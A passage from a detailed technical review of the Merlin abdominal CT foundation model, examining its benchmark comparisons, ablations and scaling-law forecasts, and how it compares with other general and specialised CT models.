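| Predicting future disease | Merlin's image network, first trained on codes only | No, but fine-tuned for this | Merlin ahead, AUROC 0.757 to 0.73 |
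| Writing reports | RadFM | No | Merlin ahead, RadGraph-F1 0.293 to 0.008 |
| Outlining organs | nnU-Net | Yes | nnU-Net ahead by about 0.006 in Dice score; Merlin ahead by 4.7% with a tenth of the training scans |
| Detecting chest conditions with a probe | CT-FM | No | Tie |
| Classifying findings and phenotypes with a probe | Google CT Foundation | No | Merlin ahead by 5.0% in F1 and 7.7% in AUROC |

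The network trained only on diagnosis codes is specialised in the weak sense that it performs one task. But it is a control, not a tool that a hospital might already use.

### Linear probes and full fine-tuning

Blankemeier and colleagues also compared image encoders directly, using the 30 findings and the 1,692 phenotypes. They trained every classifier on the labels of Merlin's training scans, using either all of them or a tenth. They tried both training only a linear probe and full fine-tuning, which also trains the encoder.

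The findings classifier had 30 outputs, one per finding. If a report didn't mention a finding, the team left that output out of the loss, so the scan could still be used to train the other outputs.

The 3D image-only networks were trained on Stanford scans without reports or codes. Software cut blocks out of each scan, rotated them and hid parts of them. The networks had to fill in the missing parts, recognise the rotation and identify which altered blocks belonged together.

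The table shows how much higher Merlin's average score was than each kind of rival's when all the training scans were used.

| Rival | Findings (F1), probe | Findings (F1), full fine-tuning | Phenotypes (AUROC), probe | Phenotypes (AUROC), full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D image-text models | 54.7% | 8.1% | 59.3% | 9.4% |
| 2D models with merged slices | 32.1% | 18.0% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
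| 3D image-only networks | 41.1% | 8.1% | 35.8% | 5.3% |
| MedImageInsight | 33.8% | Not tested | 16.6% | Not tested |
| Google CT Foundation | 5.0% | Not possible | 7.7% | Not possible |

Blankemeier and colleagues describe the 2D models' F1 as 54.7% lower than Merlin's, but the numbers only fit if Merlin's is 54.7% higher than theirs. Merlin's probe scored 0.641, and the three retrained 2D models scored between 0.423 and 0.427, which is about a third lower. The phenotype result seems to have the same error, because even if Merlin had a perfect AUROC of 1, a score 59.3% lower would be 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

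#### Why the gap shrinks

With full fine-tuning, the three retrained 2D models reached F1 scores of 0.556 to 0.576. Merlin's 8.1% lead puts it at about 0.61, slightly below its score with a probe, so the gap shrank because the 2D models improved.

If an encoder produces the same embedding for scans with and without gallstones, no linear probe can separate them. With full fine-tuning, the encoder can learn to detect gallstones from the labelled examples.

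Merlin had less to gain from this because the labels come from radiology reports, and Merlin had already trained on the reports for these scans. The retrained 2D models had used the same reports, but with one random slice at a time, so they had probably learned much less from them.

A hospital with little computing power would want an encoder that works well without retraining, and Merlin has a large advantage over the 2D models when used that way. For a developer who can retrain a whole model on 15,331 labelled scans, the choice of starting model matters much less. Merlin's estimated 0.61 is within the 95% confidence intervals of all three retrained 2D models.

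With full fine-tuning, the 3D ResNets came even closer to Merlin. Their F1 was only 3.5% lower, or about 0.02, although they had never trained on reports or codes before fine-tuning. Their AUPRC was 17% lower for phenotypes, so Merlin's earlier training helped more with those.

Blankemeier and colleagues write that the merged-slice models performed about as well as the ordinary 2D models after full fine-tuning. That is hard to reconcile with Merlin's F1 lead, which is 18.0% over the merged-slice models and 8.1% over the ordinary 2D models.

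#### Did the probes train for long enough?

Some of the phenotype probes seem to have learned very little. If Merlin's probe had an AUROC of about 0.81, as Merlin does without a probe, its 59.3% lead over the 2D models would put them at 0.51, barely better than guessing (0.5). MedImageInsight would be at 0.70. Its AUROC rose by 52.5% when the team increased the training data from a tenth of the scans to all, so it would have started at about 0.46.

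A useful embedding should do better than that, even with only 1,533 labelled scans. The probes probably fell short because the team trained each one for just 10 passes with a low learning rate. The gaps may therefore partly reflect how quickly a probe learns from each kind of embedding, not just how much information the embedding contains.

### MedImageInsight

MedImageInsight is a Microsoft model for 14 kinds of medical images, including X-rays, skin photographs and microscope slides. *MedImageInsight* (Codella, Jin and colleagues, 2024) lists about 3.8 million training examples. About 5% are from the two datasets that contain only CT images, although some of the mixed datasets also include CTs.

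The model processes a CT slice by slice, so the Merlin team combined the embeddings of 160 slices into one for the whole scan by taking the median of each value. Codella and colleagues recommend this method, but they chose it for finding similar scans, not for detecting small abnormalities.

The median across slices can miss a small finding, because a gallstone that appears in only a few of the 160 slices barely changes the median.

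The image format may also have put MedImageInsight at a disadvantage. The team converted each slice to a PNG covering Hounsfield values from -1,000 to 1,000. An ordinary 8-bit PNG has 256 grey levels, so each level would cover about 8 Hounsfield units. A 20-unit difference between a liver tumour and the surrounding tissue would then be less than three grey levels. Merlin's input covers the same range but doesn't need this rounding.

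MedImageInsight is a general 2D model, not a specialised CT tool, so Merlin's lead over it is good evidence only that a 3D model trained on abdominal CTs suits this task better than a general 2D one.

### Google CT Foundation

Google CT Foundation was the closest rival in the probe experiments. Kiraly and Traverse (2024), in *Taking medical imaging embeddings 3D*, describe it as a research tool that turns a CT volume into an embedding of 1,408 numbers. Google trained it on more than half a million CTs of body parts from the head to the extremities, along with their reports. That is over 30 times as many scans as Merlin was trained on.

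Merlin's 5.0% lead in F1 is about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. The confidence interval for Merlin's own probe runs from 0.574 to 0.701, so chance could explain this difference. When small neural networks replaced the linear probes, Merlin led by 4.1% in F1 for findings and 3.0% in AUROC for phenotypes. With a tenth of the labels, the two models were about equal on findings, but Merlin's AUROC for phenotypes was 14.7% higher.

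That last comparison gave Merlin an advantage. The classifiers on Google's and Merlin's embeddings both learned from the diagnosis codes of the same 1,533 scans, but Merlin's encoder had already been trained on the codes of all 15,331. The scans and reports also came from a hospital whose data, as far as is known, Google's model had not been trained on.

Blankemeier and colleagues acknowledge that differences in how the scans were prepared could have affected the results. Google has not released the model's weights or full details of how it was trained and how it prepares scans, so the team could only send in 25,528 scans and get embeddings back.

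The file format is one possible difference. According to Kiraly and Traverse, Google's service takes scans in DICOM, the standard hospital format, and assembles the slices itself. The Merlin team supplied NIfTI files, a research format in which the volume is already assembled, so the scans may not have gone through the steps Google designed. The effect on the embeddings is unknown.

Merlin has a practical advantage because anyone can download it and train it further. *Health AI Developer Foundations* (Kiraly, Baur and colleagues, 2024) lists CT Foundation as available only through Google's research service, which accepts only scans without identifying details.

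### A stronger general model for liver tumours

In an outside test, Merlin did less well than RADAR, another general model, which had trained on about 400,000 abdominal CTs. Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation*, training linear probes to distinguish metastases, benign haemangiomas and two kinds of primary liver cancer. The 517 patients came from a public dataset, and each had four scans taken at different times relative to the dye injection.

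| Result | Merlin | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 60.9% | 79.9% |
| Malignant tumours classified as benign haemangiomas | 44 of 421 | 5 of 421 |
| Correct diagnoses in a second dataset, without retraining | 32.9% | 65.9% |

Always answering "metastasis" would be right for 42% of the patients in the first dataset, so Merlin's embeddings do contain useful information about tumour type. But RADAR's contain much more. One likely reason is that Yamagishi and colleagues could use RADAR's separate liver embedding, while Merlin's embedding covers the whole abdomen.

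The second dataset was especially hard for Merlin. It had only 82 scans, all from the arterial phase, when the dye is still mainly in the arteries. Just 0.45% of the scans in Merlin's original dataset were from this phase.

### Did Merlin match or beat the specialists on every task?

Blankemeier and colleagues write that Merlin "outperforms carefully chosen task-specific baselines". NIH goes further, saying Merlin "exceeded or matched the specialist models across all tasks". It also says the rivals were tested on tasks "they were specifically built to handle".

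Only the organ outlining test, which accounts for 20 of the 752 tasks, compared Merlin with specialised tools. The other rivals were general models or the Merlin team's own controls.

"All tasks" is also too strong, even if the controls count as specialists:

- The paper counts each of the 20 organs and structures as a task, and Merlin failed to beat nnU-Net on eight of them even with a tenth of the training scans, where it was ahead on average.
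- For future diabetes, Merlin did slightly worse than the same network without any earlier training on CT scans.
- For the 692 phenotypes, the comparison with other networks uses averages, so it is unclear how many individual phenotypes Merlin won.

Merlin had the best average score in five types of task and was about level with nnU-Net in the sixth. nnU-Net's lead there was too small to be reliable, so NIH's word "matched" is reasonable for that comparison, but the paper's "outperforms" is not.

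In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat earlier ones. For 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, the researchers estimated a greater than 5% chance that the winning method was no better than the runner-up.

They also estimated that a typical segmentation study would need about 620 test images, ten times the usual number, to establish a small lead of 0.01 in Dice score. The exact figure depends on how much the models' scores vary from scan to scan.

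The Merlin paper does better than most of the others by giving confidence intervals for many of its results. Merlin's lead on phenotypes looks small but secure, because the lower end of its interval, 0.808, is above the 0.801 scored by the network trained only on codes.

### Which comparisons are missing?

Blankemeier and colleagues acknowledge that Merlin's relative performance is hard to judge because there were few public models for abdominal CT to compare it with, especially vision-language models. They hope Merlin can serve as a baseline for later models.

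This is a good explanation for the weak rivals in matching scans to reports and in report writing, but it is less convincing for tasks where specialised models existed. For example, Blankemeier and others published a model in 2022 that predicted several chronic diseases from abdominal CTs. The Merlin paper cites it as the basis for its choice of six diseases but doesn't compare the two models' results. The paper also cites a 2020 detector for pulmonary embolism, which is one of the 24 conditions in the chest test, but doesn't compare Merlin with it.

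The team didn't compare Merlin with any commercial product or any detector built for a single disease. A hospital that wants to detect one urgent condition, such as free air in the abdomen, can't tell from the paper whether Merlin would be better than a tool made for that condition.

*INFORM-CT* (2025) gives some outside evidence that Merlin can't always replace specialised software. It describes a system that combines language and vision-language models with segmentation tools to recommend what to do about abnormalities found by chance on abdominal CTs. In one experiment, its developers replaced the segmentation steps with text questions for Merlin to answer. They concluded from the results that segmentation was critical and that a vision-language model couldn't replace it. However, they tested Merlin with written prompts, not the version with an added decoder that can outline organs.

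The team didn't compare Merlin with radiologists either. According to Yamagishi and colleagues, another general CT model, RADAR, outperformed most of the 26 radiologists it was compared with in a test on abdominal CTs.

Merlin's scores for findings can't replace a study like that, because they are measured against labels from radiologists' reports. If a radiologist wrongly ruled out a finding that Merlin detected, Merlin's correct answer would count as an error.

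## What in Merlin's training produces its results, and would more data help?

Merlin's ability to answer written prompts depends heavily on splitting the radiology reports by organ during training. Starting from weights learned on ordinary photographs also helped, while the diagnosis codes added little. More scans would probably improve Merlin, but slowly. According to the team's formula, doubling the training data raises the average F1 for findings by only about 4%.

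### Removing one ingredient at a time

Blankemeier and colleagues ran ablation studies on several parts of Merlin's training, retraining the model with one part removed or changed to find out how much that part contributes. The table shows F1 for the 30 findings, Recall@1 in pools of 64 for matching scans to text, and AUROC for phenotypes and future disease.

| Version | Findings | Scan to findings section | Scan to impression | Phenotypes | Future disease |
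|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | 0.741 | 0.696 | 0.253 | 0.812 | 0.757 |
| Reports not split | 0.656 | 0.726 | 0.275 | 0.814 | 0.757 |
| Random starting weights | 0.698 | 0.583 | 0.202 | 0.786 | Not given |
| Reports only, no codes | 0.730 | 0.692 | 0.265 | Not tested | 0.758 |
| Codes first, then reports | 0.735 | 0.561 | 0.228 | 0.807 | Not given |
| Codes only, no reports | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible | 0.801 | 0.73 |

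The final Merlin is the best version for findings, but the version trained on unsplit reports is better at matching and very slightly better at phenotypes.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The paper doesn't mention training any version more than once, and a second training run with the same settings could easily differ by 0.01.

### Why splitting the reports helps

Without splitting, the F1 for findings falls from 0.741 to 0.656, almost as low as Merlin's score of 0.647 at the out-of-state hospital. The paper's text gives the drop as 7.9 points, but its averages differ by 8.5.

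The likely reason is that prompts are much shorter than whole findings sections, which is why the team split the reports. Snippets such as "liver: normal" and "vasculature: patent" train the text encoder to match short phrases to scans.

Splitting the reports lowered Recall@1 on the matching tests from 0.726 to 0.696, probably because those tests use whole report sections, which are closer to the unsplit reports. But when the team trained on codes first and reports second, splitting raised Recall@1 slightly, from 0.547 to 0.561.

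Training text should resemble the text people will use later, and studies of chest CTs support this. In *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, training on single report sentences instead of whole reports raised AUROC by about 20 points on a 100-point scale. Converting the sentences into named findings added another 4 points, more than half of which came from marking each finding as present, absent or uncertain.

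The choice of text encoder can also matter. In *GreenRFM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) compared three encoders on chest CTs. The one built for radiology reports reached an AUROC of 0.848, while the two built for broader medical text reached 0.784 and 0.804. Merlin also uses an encoder built for broader medical text, and its team didn't vary the encoder in its ablations.

### Why photographs help with CT scans

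Starting from random weights lowered Merlin's average score on every task in the table for which the paper gives a number. The number of phenotypes with an AUROC above 0.85 fell from 259 to 117.

A 152-layer network has many weights to set, and 15,331 scans are few for that purpose, so it helps to start with a network that can already detect edges and textures. This advantage might shrink with more scans or longer training, but the team didn't test that.

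### Why diagnosis codes add little

Adding the codes to the reports raised the F1 for findings from 0.730 to 0.741, but the confidence intervals overlap. Adding the codes also slightly lowered the score for matching scans to impressions.

Adding diagnosis codes to the reports didn't improve prediction of future disease either, even though the outcomes in that test are diagnosis codes. Training on reports alone gave an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.757 for both together and 0.73 for codes alone. The report probably already contains much of the information a code gives about the image.

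Blankemeier and colleagues conclude that the reports account for most of the gains and that the codes may not be worth the added complexity where they are hard to get. Other hospitals could therefore train a similar model without linking scans to patient records. They would lose Merlin's built-in phenotype predictions but could train a separate classifier for those.

The order of training matters more than the codes. Training on codes first and reports second gave a Recall@1 of 0.561 for findings sections, compared with 0.692 for reports alone. The first stage may teach the image encoder to ignore details that help tell patients apart but have no code, such as a harmless cyst. The two-stage version also used a higher learning rate at first, so the order may not be the only cause.

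Labels taken from the reports may be more useful than diagnosis codes. Li and colleagues used a language model to extract such labels, then trained their image encoder on them directly. This raised the AUROC on chest scans from 0.806 to 0.838.

### How much the network's design matters

Among the image networks trained on codes alone, increasing the ResNet from 50 to 152 layers raised its AUROC for phenotypes only slightly, from 0.798 to 0.801. The three sizes of ConvNeXt, another network design, scored 0.768, 0.761 and 0.773 from smallest to largest, although the paper says performance improves consistently with model size.

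The depth of the filters made a bigger difference for ConvNeXt. Its filters originally covered seven slices, and reducing this to three raised the AUROC from 0.773 to 0.789. At the original spacing of 3 mm, seven slices span 21 mm, while seven voxels within a slice span only 10.5 mm. Three slices span 9 mm, so the smaller filter covers a block of tissue closer to a cube.

### Why altering the scans made Merlin worse

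Developers often alter training images at random so that a model learns to cope with variation. This is called augmentation. The Merlin team tried a weak and a strong version:

| Change | Share of scans | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 16% | 0.8 to 1.2 times | 0.6 to 1.4 times |
| Random noise, standard deviation | 10% | Up to 0.1 | Up to 0.3 |
| Brightness curve (gamma) | 15% | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
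| Rotation | 16% | None | Up to 15 degrees |
| Horizontal flip | 50% | None | Yes |

Both versions lowered the F1 for findings, and the strong one did more damage. The paper shows the scores only in a chart.

Blankemeier and colleagues suspect that the altered scans no longer matched their reports. Flipping is the clearest example, because it makes fluid around the left lung appear around the right, while the report still reads "left". Zooming can cause a similar mismatch. Enlarging a scan 1.4 times in each dimension multiplies every volume by 2.7, so a normal 200 ml spleen appears to measure almost 550 ml, but it is still described as normal in the report.

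The noise may also have been too strong. If the team added it after rescaling the scan values to between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 equals 200 Hounsfield units, enough to hide most differences between soft tissues.

The team didn't test each change separately, so it isn't clear which did the most harm. Flipping can't be the whole explanation, because the weak version didn't include it. Training time is another possible cause, since the team trained every version for 100 passes through the data and a model may need more when the images keep changing. Blankemeier and colleagues think augmentation might still help with a larger dataset.

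### What the scaling laws predict

To estimate the value of more data, the team trained Merlin on 1%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 100% of its 15,331 training scans. They then fitted a formula called a scaling law to the results. With D as the number of training scans, the formulas for findings and phenotypes are:

F1 = 0.458 × D^0.0524

AUROC = 0.479 × D^0.0568

For the full training set, 15,331^0.0524 is 1.657, and 0.458 × 1.657 = 0.76. Doubling the data multiplies F1 by 2^0.0524, or about 1.04, whatever the starting point. To find how many scans an F1 of 0.85 would take, the formula can be turned around:

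D = (0.85 / 0.458)^(1 / 0.0524) ≈ 133,000

| Training scans | Predicted F1, findings | Predicted AUROC, phenotypes |
|---|---|---|
| 153 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 1,533 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 15,331 | 0.76 (measured: 0.741) | 0.83 (measured: 0.812) |
| 30,662 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 133,000 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 425,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The formulas also make it possible to compare the training choices in the ablation study with adding more scans. Splitting the reports raised F1 by 13%, about as much as the formula predicts for ten times as many scans. Starting from a model trained on photographs helped about as much as having three times as many scans, and adding the diagnosis codes helped about as much as having a third more scans.

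Collecting 133,000 scans would be harder than training on them. The team gathered 25,528 scans in almost six years, and at that rate 133,000 would take about 30 years. At Merlin's training speed, 100 passes through 133,000 scans would take about two months on the same GPU.

### Why the formulas can't hold for long

The AUROC formula gives a perfect score of 1 at about 425,000 scans and impossible scores above 1 beyond that. Real scores would level off earlier because some diagnosis codes describe conditions that aren't visible on the scan.

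The levelling off may already have begun, since both formulas predict higher scores for the full training set than Merlin achieved. A third formula, for phenotype AUPRC, also predicts too high a score, 0.157 against a measured 0.142. If F1 grows at the predicted rate from the measured 0.741, reaching 0.85 would take about 210,000 scans instead of 133,000.

A different type of formula gives a lower forecast. If each tenfold increase in data shrinks the gap between the AUROC and 1 by the same proportion, a curve that matches the team's formula at 1,533 and 15,331 scans gives an AUROC of 0.91 at 425,000 scans, where the team's formula gives 1. Five training sizes are too few to settle which curve is right so far beyond the data.

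*Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) also warns against relying on such forecasts, citing studies in which performance on later tasks stopped improving with scale or got worse. Blankemeier and colleagues note that a larger dataset may require a different network, since they chose Merlin's design for the current amount of data. They also expect higher image resolution to help, but the formulas don't account for resolution.

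The formulas describe scores on Stanford scans, so they don't predict how much scores at other hospitals would improve with more Stanford data. Li and colleagues argue that larger datasets can't remove all differences between hospitals, because radiologists differ in what they consider worth reporting. When Chinese radiologists reread CT-RATE scans labelled as showing a hiatal hernia, they considered only 33.9% of the hernias reportable by local standards. Further training on local scans raised the average AUROC of Li and colleagues' model at one Chinese hospital from 0.705 to 0.821.

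### Later models with more data

Several later models were trained on far more scans than Merlin. *Learning to Read Where to Look* (2026) introduces one, RadFinder, and gives the size of another, SPECTRE. Moreno-Aguado, Magallón and colleagues describe a third, VoxelFM, in *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026).

| Model | Training data | Size relative to Merlin's | What it learned from | Source |
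|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadFinder | 98,000 CTs, plus public datasets | More than 6 times | Full reports and short disease labels | *Learning to Read Where to Look* |
| VoxelFM | 137,000 CTs | 9 times | Images only | Moreno-Aguado and colleagues |
| CT-FM | 148,000 CTs | 10 times | Images only | *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography* |
| SPECTRE | 230,000 CTs | 15 times | Images alone and images with reports | *Learning to Read Where to Look* |
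| RADAR | 424,911 abdominal CTs | 28 times | Reports split by body structure | Yamagishi and colleagues |
| nnFoundation | 2.1 million scans, about 560,000 of them CTs | 137 times (CTs only: 36) | Images only | Harsy and colleagues |

According to *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation*, another model, HoloCT, draws on a collection of 195,921 CTs, but its developers kept some of them for testing.

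RADAR is the closest model to a larger Merlin because it also learned from abdominal scans and their reports. Its dataset is almost exactly the size at which Merlin's AUROC formula predicts a perfect score. RADAR also splits reports more finely. *RADAR* describes 15 million pairs of text and anatomical structures, about 35 per scan, while Merlin's training used 12 regions. RADAR divides the image as well as the text, using software that outlines the structures.

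This makes it hard to tell how much the additional data contributed. Yamagishi and colleagues note that RADAR differs from Merlin in the number of scans, the range of contrast phases and the use of separate organs, and that they couldn't separate the effects of these factors in their study. RADAR's developers have also released RADAR+, a version they trained from scratch on Merlin's training scans. Because the scans are the same, comparing RADAR+ with Merlin would show more clearly what the training method adds.

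Researchers disagree about whether to train on reports. Moreno-Aguado and colleagues suspect that there are too few CTs with reports to train a reliable vision-language model, so they trained VoxelFM on images alone. That is reasonable for a team using public data, but some hospitals have far more reports than the public datasets contain. RADAR's 424,911 examinations, for example, came from a single institution.

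Harsy and colleagues also trained their network without the reports, by hiding parts of each scan and having the network fill them in. This worked best of the methods they tried, but seven of the nine datasets they used to choose a method tested outlining or locating things, where exact shapes matter. Blankemeier and colleagues suspect that learning to reconstruct shapes makes a model less suited to classifying scans. Harsy and colleagues found some support for this, since their own network, which is convolutional like Merlin's, could fall short on tasks that require understanding the whole scan.

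## Do general CT models beat specialised ones in other studies?

General CT models have beaten specialised ones in several studies, usually after further training on the task. Without that training, they can produce many false alarms or confuse one disease with another. Simple organ measurements can beat a large vision model when a finding depends on size or density. Only some of these comparisons included Merlin.

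### Bowel injuries in accident patients

Bowel injuries are rare after an accident but often deadly if doctors miss them. *Beyond Calibration* (Raythatha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared two general models with three specialised ones at detecting these injuries on abdominal CTs from 23 centres. Only 71 of the 3,147 patients in the training set had a bowel injury. The test set had 42 patients with a bowel injury and 58 who had instead injured their liver, spleen or a kidney.

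MedCLIP, the first general model, used five written prompts and no training examples. It flagged a patient if at least four prompts gave a positive result. RadDINO, the second, used a linear probe. The specialised models were a convolutional network, a transformer and a retrained version of Team Oxygen's system, which had won a competition on this dataset.

The table gives AUROC, sensitivity (recall) and specificity, the share of patients without a bowel injury whom the model correctly labels negative. The last column comes from 50 additional patients with no abdominal disease.

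| Model | Kind | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity, another organ injured | Specificity, healthy abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | General | 0.64 | 90.5% | 32.8% | 84.0% |
| RadDINO | General | 0.68 | 78.6% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | Specialised | 0.64 | 73.8% | 55.2% | 96.0% |
| Transformer | Specialised | 0.58 | 42.9% | 75.9% | 100% |
| Team Oxygen | Specialised | 0.64 | 40.5% | 87.9% | 100% |

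None of the models did well, and the differences in AUROC are small enough to be due to chance. Specificity was lower in patients with another injured organ than in those with a healthy abdomen, by 50 to 51 percentage points for the general models and 12 to 41 points for the specialised ones. No patient in either group had a bowel injury, so the rarity of bowel injuries can't explain the drop.

Raythatha and colleagues call the problem "organ confusion". A torn liver and a torn bowel can both leak fluid into the abdomen. A general model may have learned that this fluid is abnormal without learning how to tell which organ it came from. Training on labelled examples of bowel injury should teach a model to tell the two injuries apart.

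That explanation is plausible, but the drop in specificity also depends on how readily a model raises an alarm. In the main test, sensitivity and specificity add up to almost the same total for RadDINO (128.6), the convolutional network (129.0) and Team Oxygen (128.4). With a stricter cut-off, RadDINO would probably have raised fewer false alarms and missed more injuries, much like Team Oxygen. The convolutional network, whose sensitivity was close to RadDINO's, lost 41 points of specificity, compared with 50 for RadDINO.

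Also, the 50 test patients with a healthy abdomen came from the training set, so every model except MedCLIP had probably already learned from them. This may have inflated those models' near-perfect specificity in the last column.

If 2.3% of patients have a bowel injury, as in the training set, Raythatha and colleagues estimate that only about 3% of the general models' alarms would be correct. More than 99% of their all-clears would be correct, which might make the models useful for ruling out an injury, but an all-clear only lowers the risk from 2.3% to between 0.7% and 1%. Most all-clears would be correct anyway, because 97.7% of patients have no bowel injury. The 3% estimate for alarms is too low because it assumes that every patient without a bowel injury has another injured organ. If none of them did, about 12% of MedCLIP's alarms would be correct.

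Both general models process 2D slices and were trained mainly on chest images, so the result may not apply to a 3D abdominal model like Merlin. But Merlin did no better on scans from this collection. With written prompts, it averaged an AUROC of 0.62 over nine findings in Wu and colleagues' test.

### One general model against 82 specialised networks

*A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* reports the broadest comparison, testing a model called HoloCT on 346 tasks. HoloCT combines a language model with a decoder for outlining, so it can answer a question about a scan and mark the relevant area. For comparison, its developers trained 82 nnU-Nets for outlining, one on each dataset, and 3D ResNet-18 classifiers for detecting lesions.

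The table compares HoloCT with the nnU-Nets. "Familiar" datasets are those that supplied some of HoloCT's training scans, although the test scans were new to the model.

| Test | Measure | HoloCT | nnU-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining 272 structures and lesions, familiar datasets | Dice | 0.816 | 0.799 |
| Outlining 37 structures and lesions, new datasets | Dice | 0.658 | 0.319 |
| Outlining five kinds of lesion at three hospitals, after training there | Dice | 0.696 | 0.681 |
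| Detecting one kind of lesion, familiar datasets | F1 | 0.651 | 0.458 |
| Detecting one kind of lesion, new datasets, after training on them | F1 | 0.859 | 0.767 |
| Detecting several kinds at once, familiar datasets | F1 | 0.718 | 0.368 |
| Detecting several kinds at once, new datasets, after training on them | F1 | 0.776 | 0.647 |

In outlining, HoloCT leads nnU-Net by less than 0.02 when both have trained on data like the test scans. Its lead is far larger on new datasets, probably because each nnU-Net learned from only one dataset while HoloCT learned from many. This helps hospitals without outlined scans of their own, but a hospital that has them could train an nnU-Net and get almost the same result.

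The detection scores are harder to interpret because the developers counted an nnU-Net result as positive if the network marked even one voxel. Ignoring very small marks might have removed many false alarms. nnU-Net is designed to outline things, and a developer who wanted a detector would normally set a minimum size for marks.

In a test on nine kinds of lesion from new datasets, without further training, HoloCT had an F1 of 0.397, compared with 0.050 and 0.036 for the specialised networks ResNet-18 and nnU-Net. The specialised networks hadn't learned labels for six of the nine kinds, so they automatically scored 0 on those. Their averages on the other three work out at 0.15 and 0.11, which is still poor.

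The paper's abstract reports that HoloCT outperformed competing models by 18.2 points in outlining lesions at the hospitals. This number is the average of two leads. HoloCT was about 35 points ahead of VoxTell, another general model, when neither had trained on the hospitals' scans, but only 1.5 points ahead of nnU-Net after HoloCT and nnU-Net had both trained on them.

HoloCT also did better than four radiologists in each of two tests. It classified 115 of 141 thyroid scans correctly, compared with 110 for the best radiologist, and 147 of 166 colon scans, compared with 138. These differences could be due to chance. On the thyroid scans, for example, HoloCT was right and the best radiologist wrong in 11 cases, while the reverse was true in six. The reported scores imply that 109 of the thyroid scans were positive, so answering yes every time would have been correct for 77% of them. HoloCT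 had trained on other scans from the same two hospitals.

The developers kept all test scans out of HoloCT's training. They found that VoxTell had trained on annotations from the test set of a chest benchmark, which gave it an advantage, but HoloCT still had the higher Dice score there (0.291 compared with 0.259). They didn't test Merlin.

Training the larger version of HoloCT took about 4,500 GPU hours on Nvidia H100s, while Merlin took 160 hours on a single, less powerful GPU.

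### Findings that depend on size or density

Some findings are essentially measurements. Radiologists diagnose an abdominal aortic aneurysm from the aorta's diameter, and a fatty liver looks darker than normal compared with the spleen. *CT-IDP* (Dahal and Lo, 2026) tested whether software that measures organs directly can detect such findings better than a vision model.

CT-IDP uses TotalSegmentator to outline the organs, then calculates more than 900 measurements, such as volumes, diameters and average Hounsfield values. For each finding, a simple classifier selects the useful measurements and gives each a weight, so a doctor can trace every prediction back to specific measurements.

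The comparison model was DINOv3, a general vision transformer that Dahal and Lo trained further on the same scans from Merlin's public dataset. Both methods had labels for every finding, so the study compares measurements with learned image features, not a specialised tool with an unadapted general model.

CT-IDP had a slightly higher average AUROC on all three test sets:

- 0.897 to 0.880 on Merlin's test set (22 findings)
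- 0.877 to 0.857 on 2,000 scans from a private hospital dataset (21 findings)
- 0.780 to 0.756 on 1,107 scans from the public AMOS dataset (8 findings)

The small average leads hide large differences between findings. Positive numbers in this table mean that CT-IDP had the higher AUROC.

| Finding | Merlin's test set | Private hospital dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fatty liver | +0.156 | +0.064 |
| Aneurysm of the abdominal aorta | +0.141 | Only in a chart |
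| Gallstones | +0.111 | +0.255 |
| Shrunken pancreas | +0.099 | +0.121 |
| Bowel obstruction | -0.080 | -0.119 |
| Swollen kidney from blocked urine flow | -0.085 | +0.005 |
| Free air | -0.102 | -0.126 |

Fatty liver shows why measuring can work better. If the liver averages 40 Hounsfield units and the spleen 55, the 15-unit difference is less than 1% of the vision model's input range of -1,000 to 1,000. Averaging hundreds of thousands of voxels in each organ makes that difference easy to measure, but a network trained only on yes-or-no labels has to learn to compare the two organs on its own.

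Free air can appear in small pockets almost anywhere in the abdomen, and no organ outline captures it well. Bowel obstruction depends on how the loops of bowel are arranged, which is also hard to reduce to a few measurements.

The same pattern appears within individual findings. CT-IDP had an AUROC of 0.97 for gallstones that contain a lot of calcium, which makes them bright on CT, but 0.55 for other gallstones, where DINOv3 scored 0.65. For kidney cysts in the AMOS dataset, CT-IDP's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.94 when the test included only cysts of at least 5 ml. About 62% of the reported cysts measured less than 2 ml.

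A classifier that uses measurements can also rely on the wrong ones. CT-IDP scored 0.063 lower than DINOv3 on enlarged livers in the private dataset. Dahal and Lo found that the classifier's third-largest weight was on the difference in density between liver and spleen, which is a sign of fat, not size. Reports in the training data may have mentioned fatty and enlarged livers together. Such a mistake would be much harder to find in an embedding of 2,048 numbers.

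Dahal and Lo didn't try many vision models. The one they used averaged its features over all slices, which could dilute the signal from a short aneurysm, so a different design might reduce CT-IDP's lead. They also didn't compare CT-IDP with Merlin. Merlin's AUROC for fatty liver was 0.67 in an outside test with written prompts. CT-IDP's was 0.949, but it had learned from labelled examples.

### Merlin against VoxelFM and Pillar-0

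Moreno-Aguado and colleagues compared their model, VoxelFM, with Merlin and three other general models on seven types of task. They left all the image encoders unchanged and trained only small networks on top. These are some of the results for VoxelFM and Merlin:

| Task | Measure | VoxelFM | Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal findings, Merlin dataset | AUROC | 0.797 | 0.810 |
| Chest findings, CT-RATE | AUROC | 0.870 | 0.798 |
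| Clots in the lung arteries | AUROC | 0.760 | 0.597 |
| Estimating lung capacity | Average error, in standard deviations | 0.591 | 0.718 |
| Ranking lung cancer patients by survival | C-index | 0.602 | 0.533 |
| Finding a scan with the same abnormality | Share found in the top 10 of 100 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| Locating lung nodules | Average error | 8.4 mm | 19.7 mm |
| Outlining 117 structures | Dice, averaged over structures | 0.594 | 0.328 |
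| Writing chest reports | F1 for 18 findings | 0.432 | 0.327 |

The C-index is like AUROC but accounts for time. It is the chance that, of two patients, the model predicts a higher risk for the one who dies sooner.

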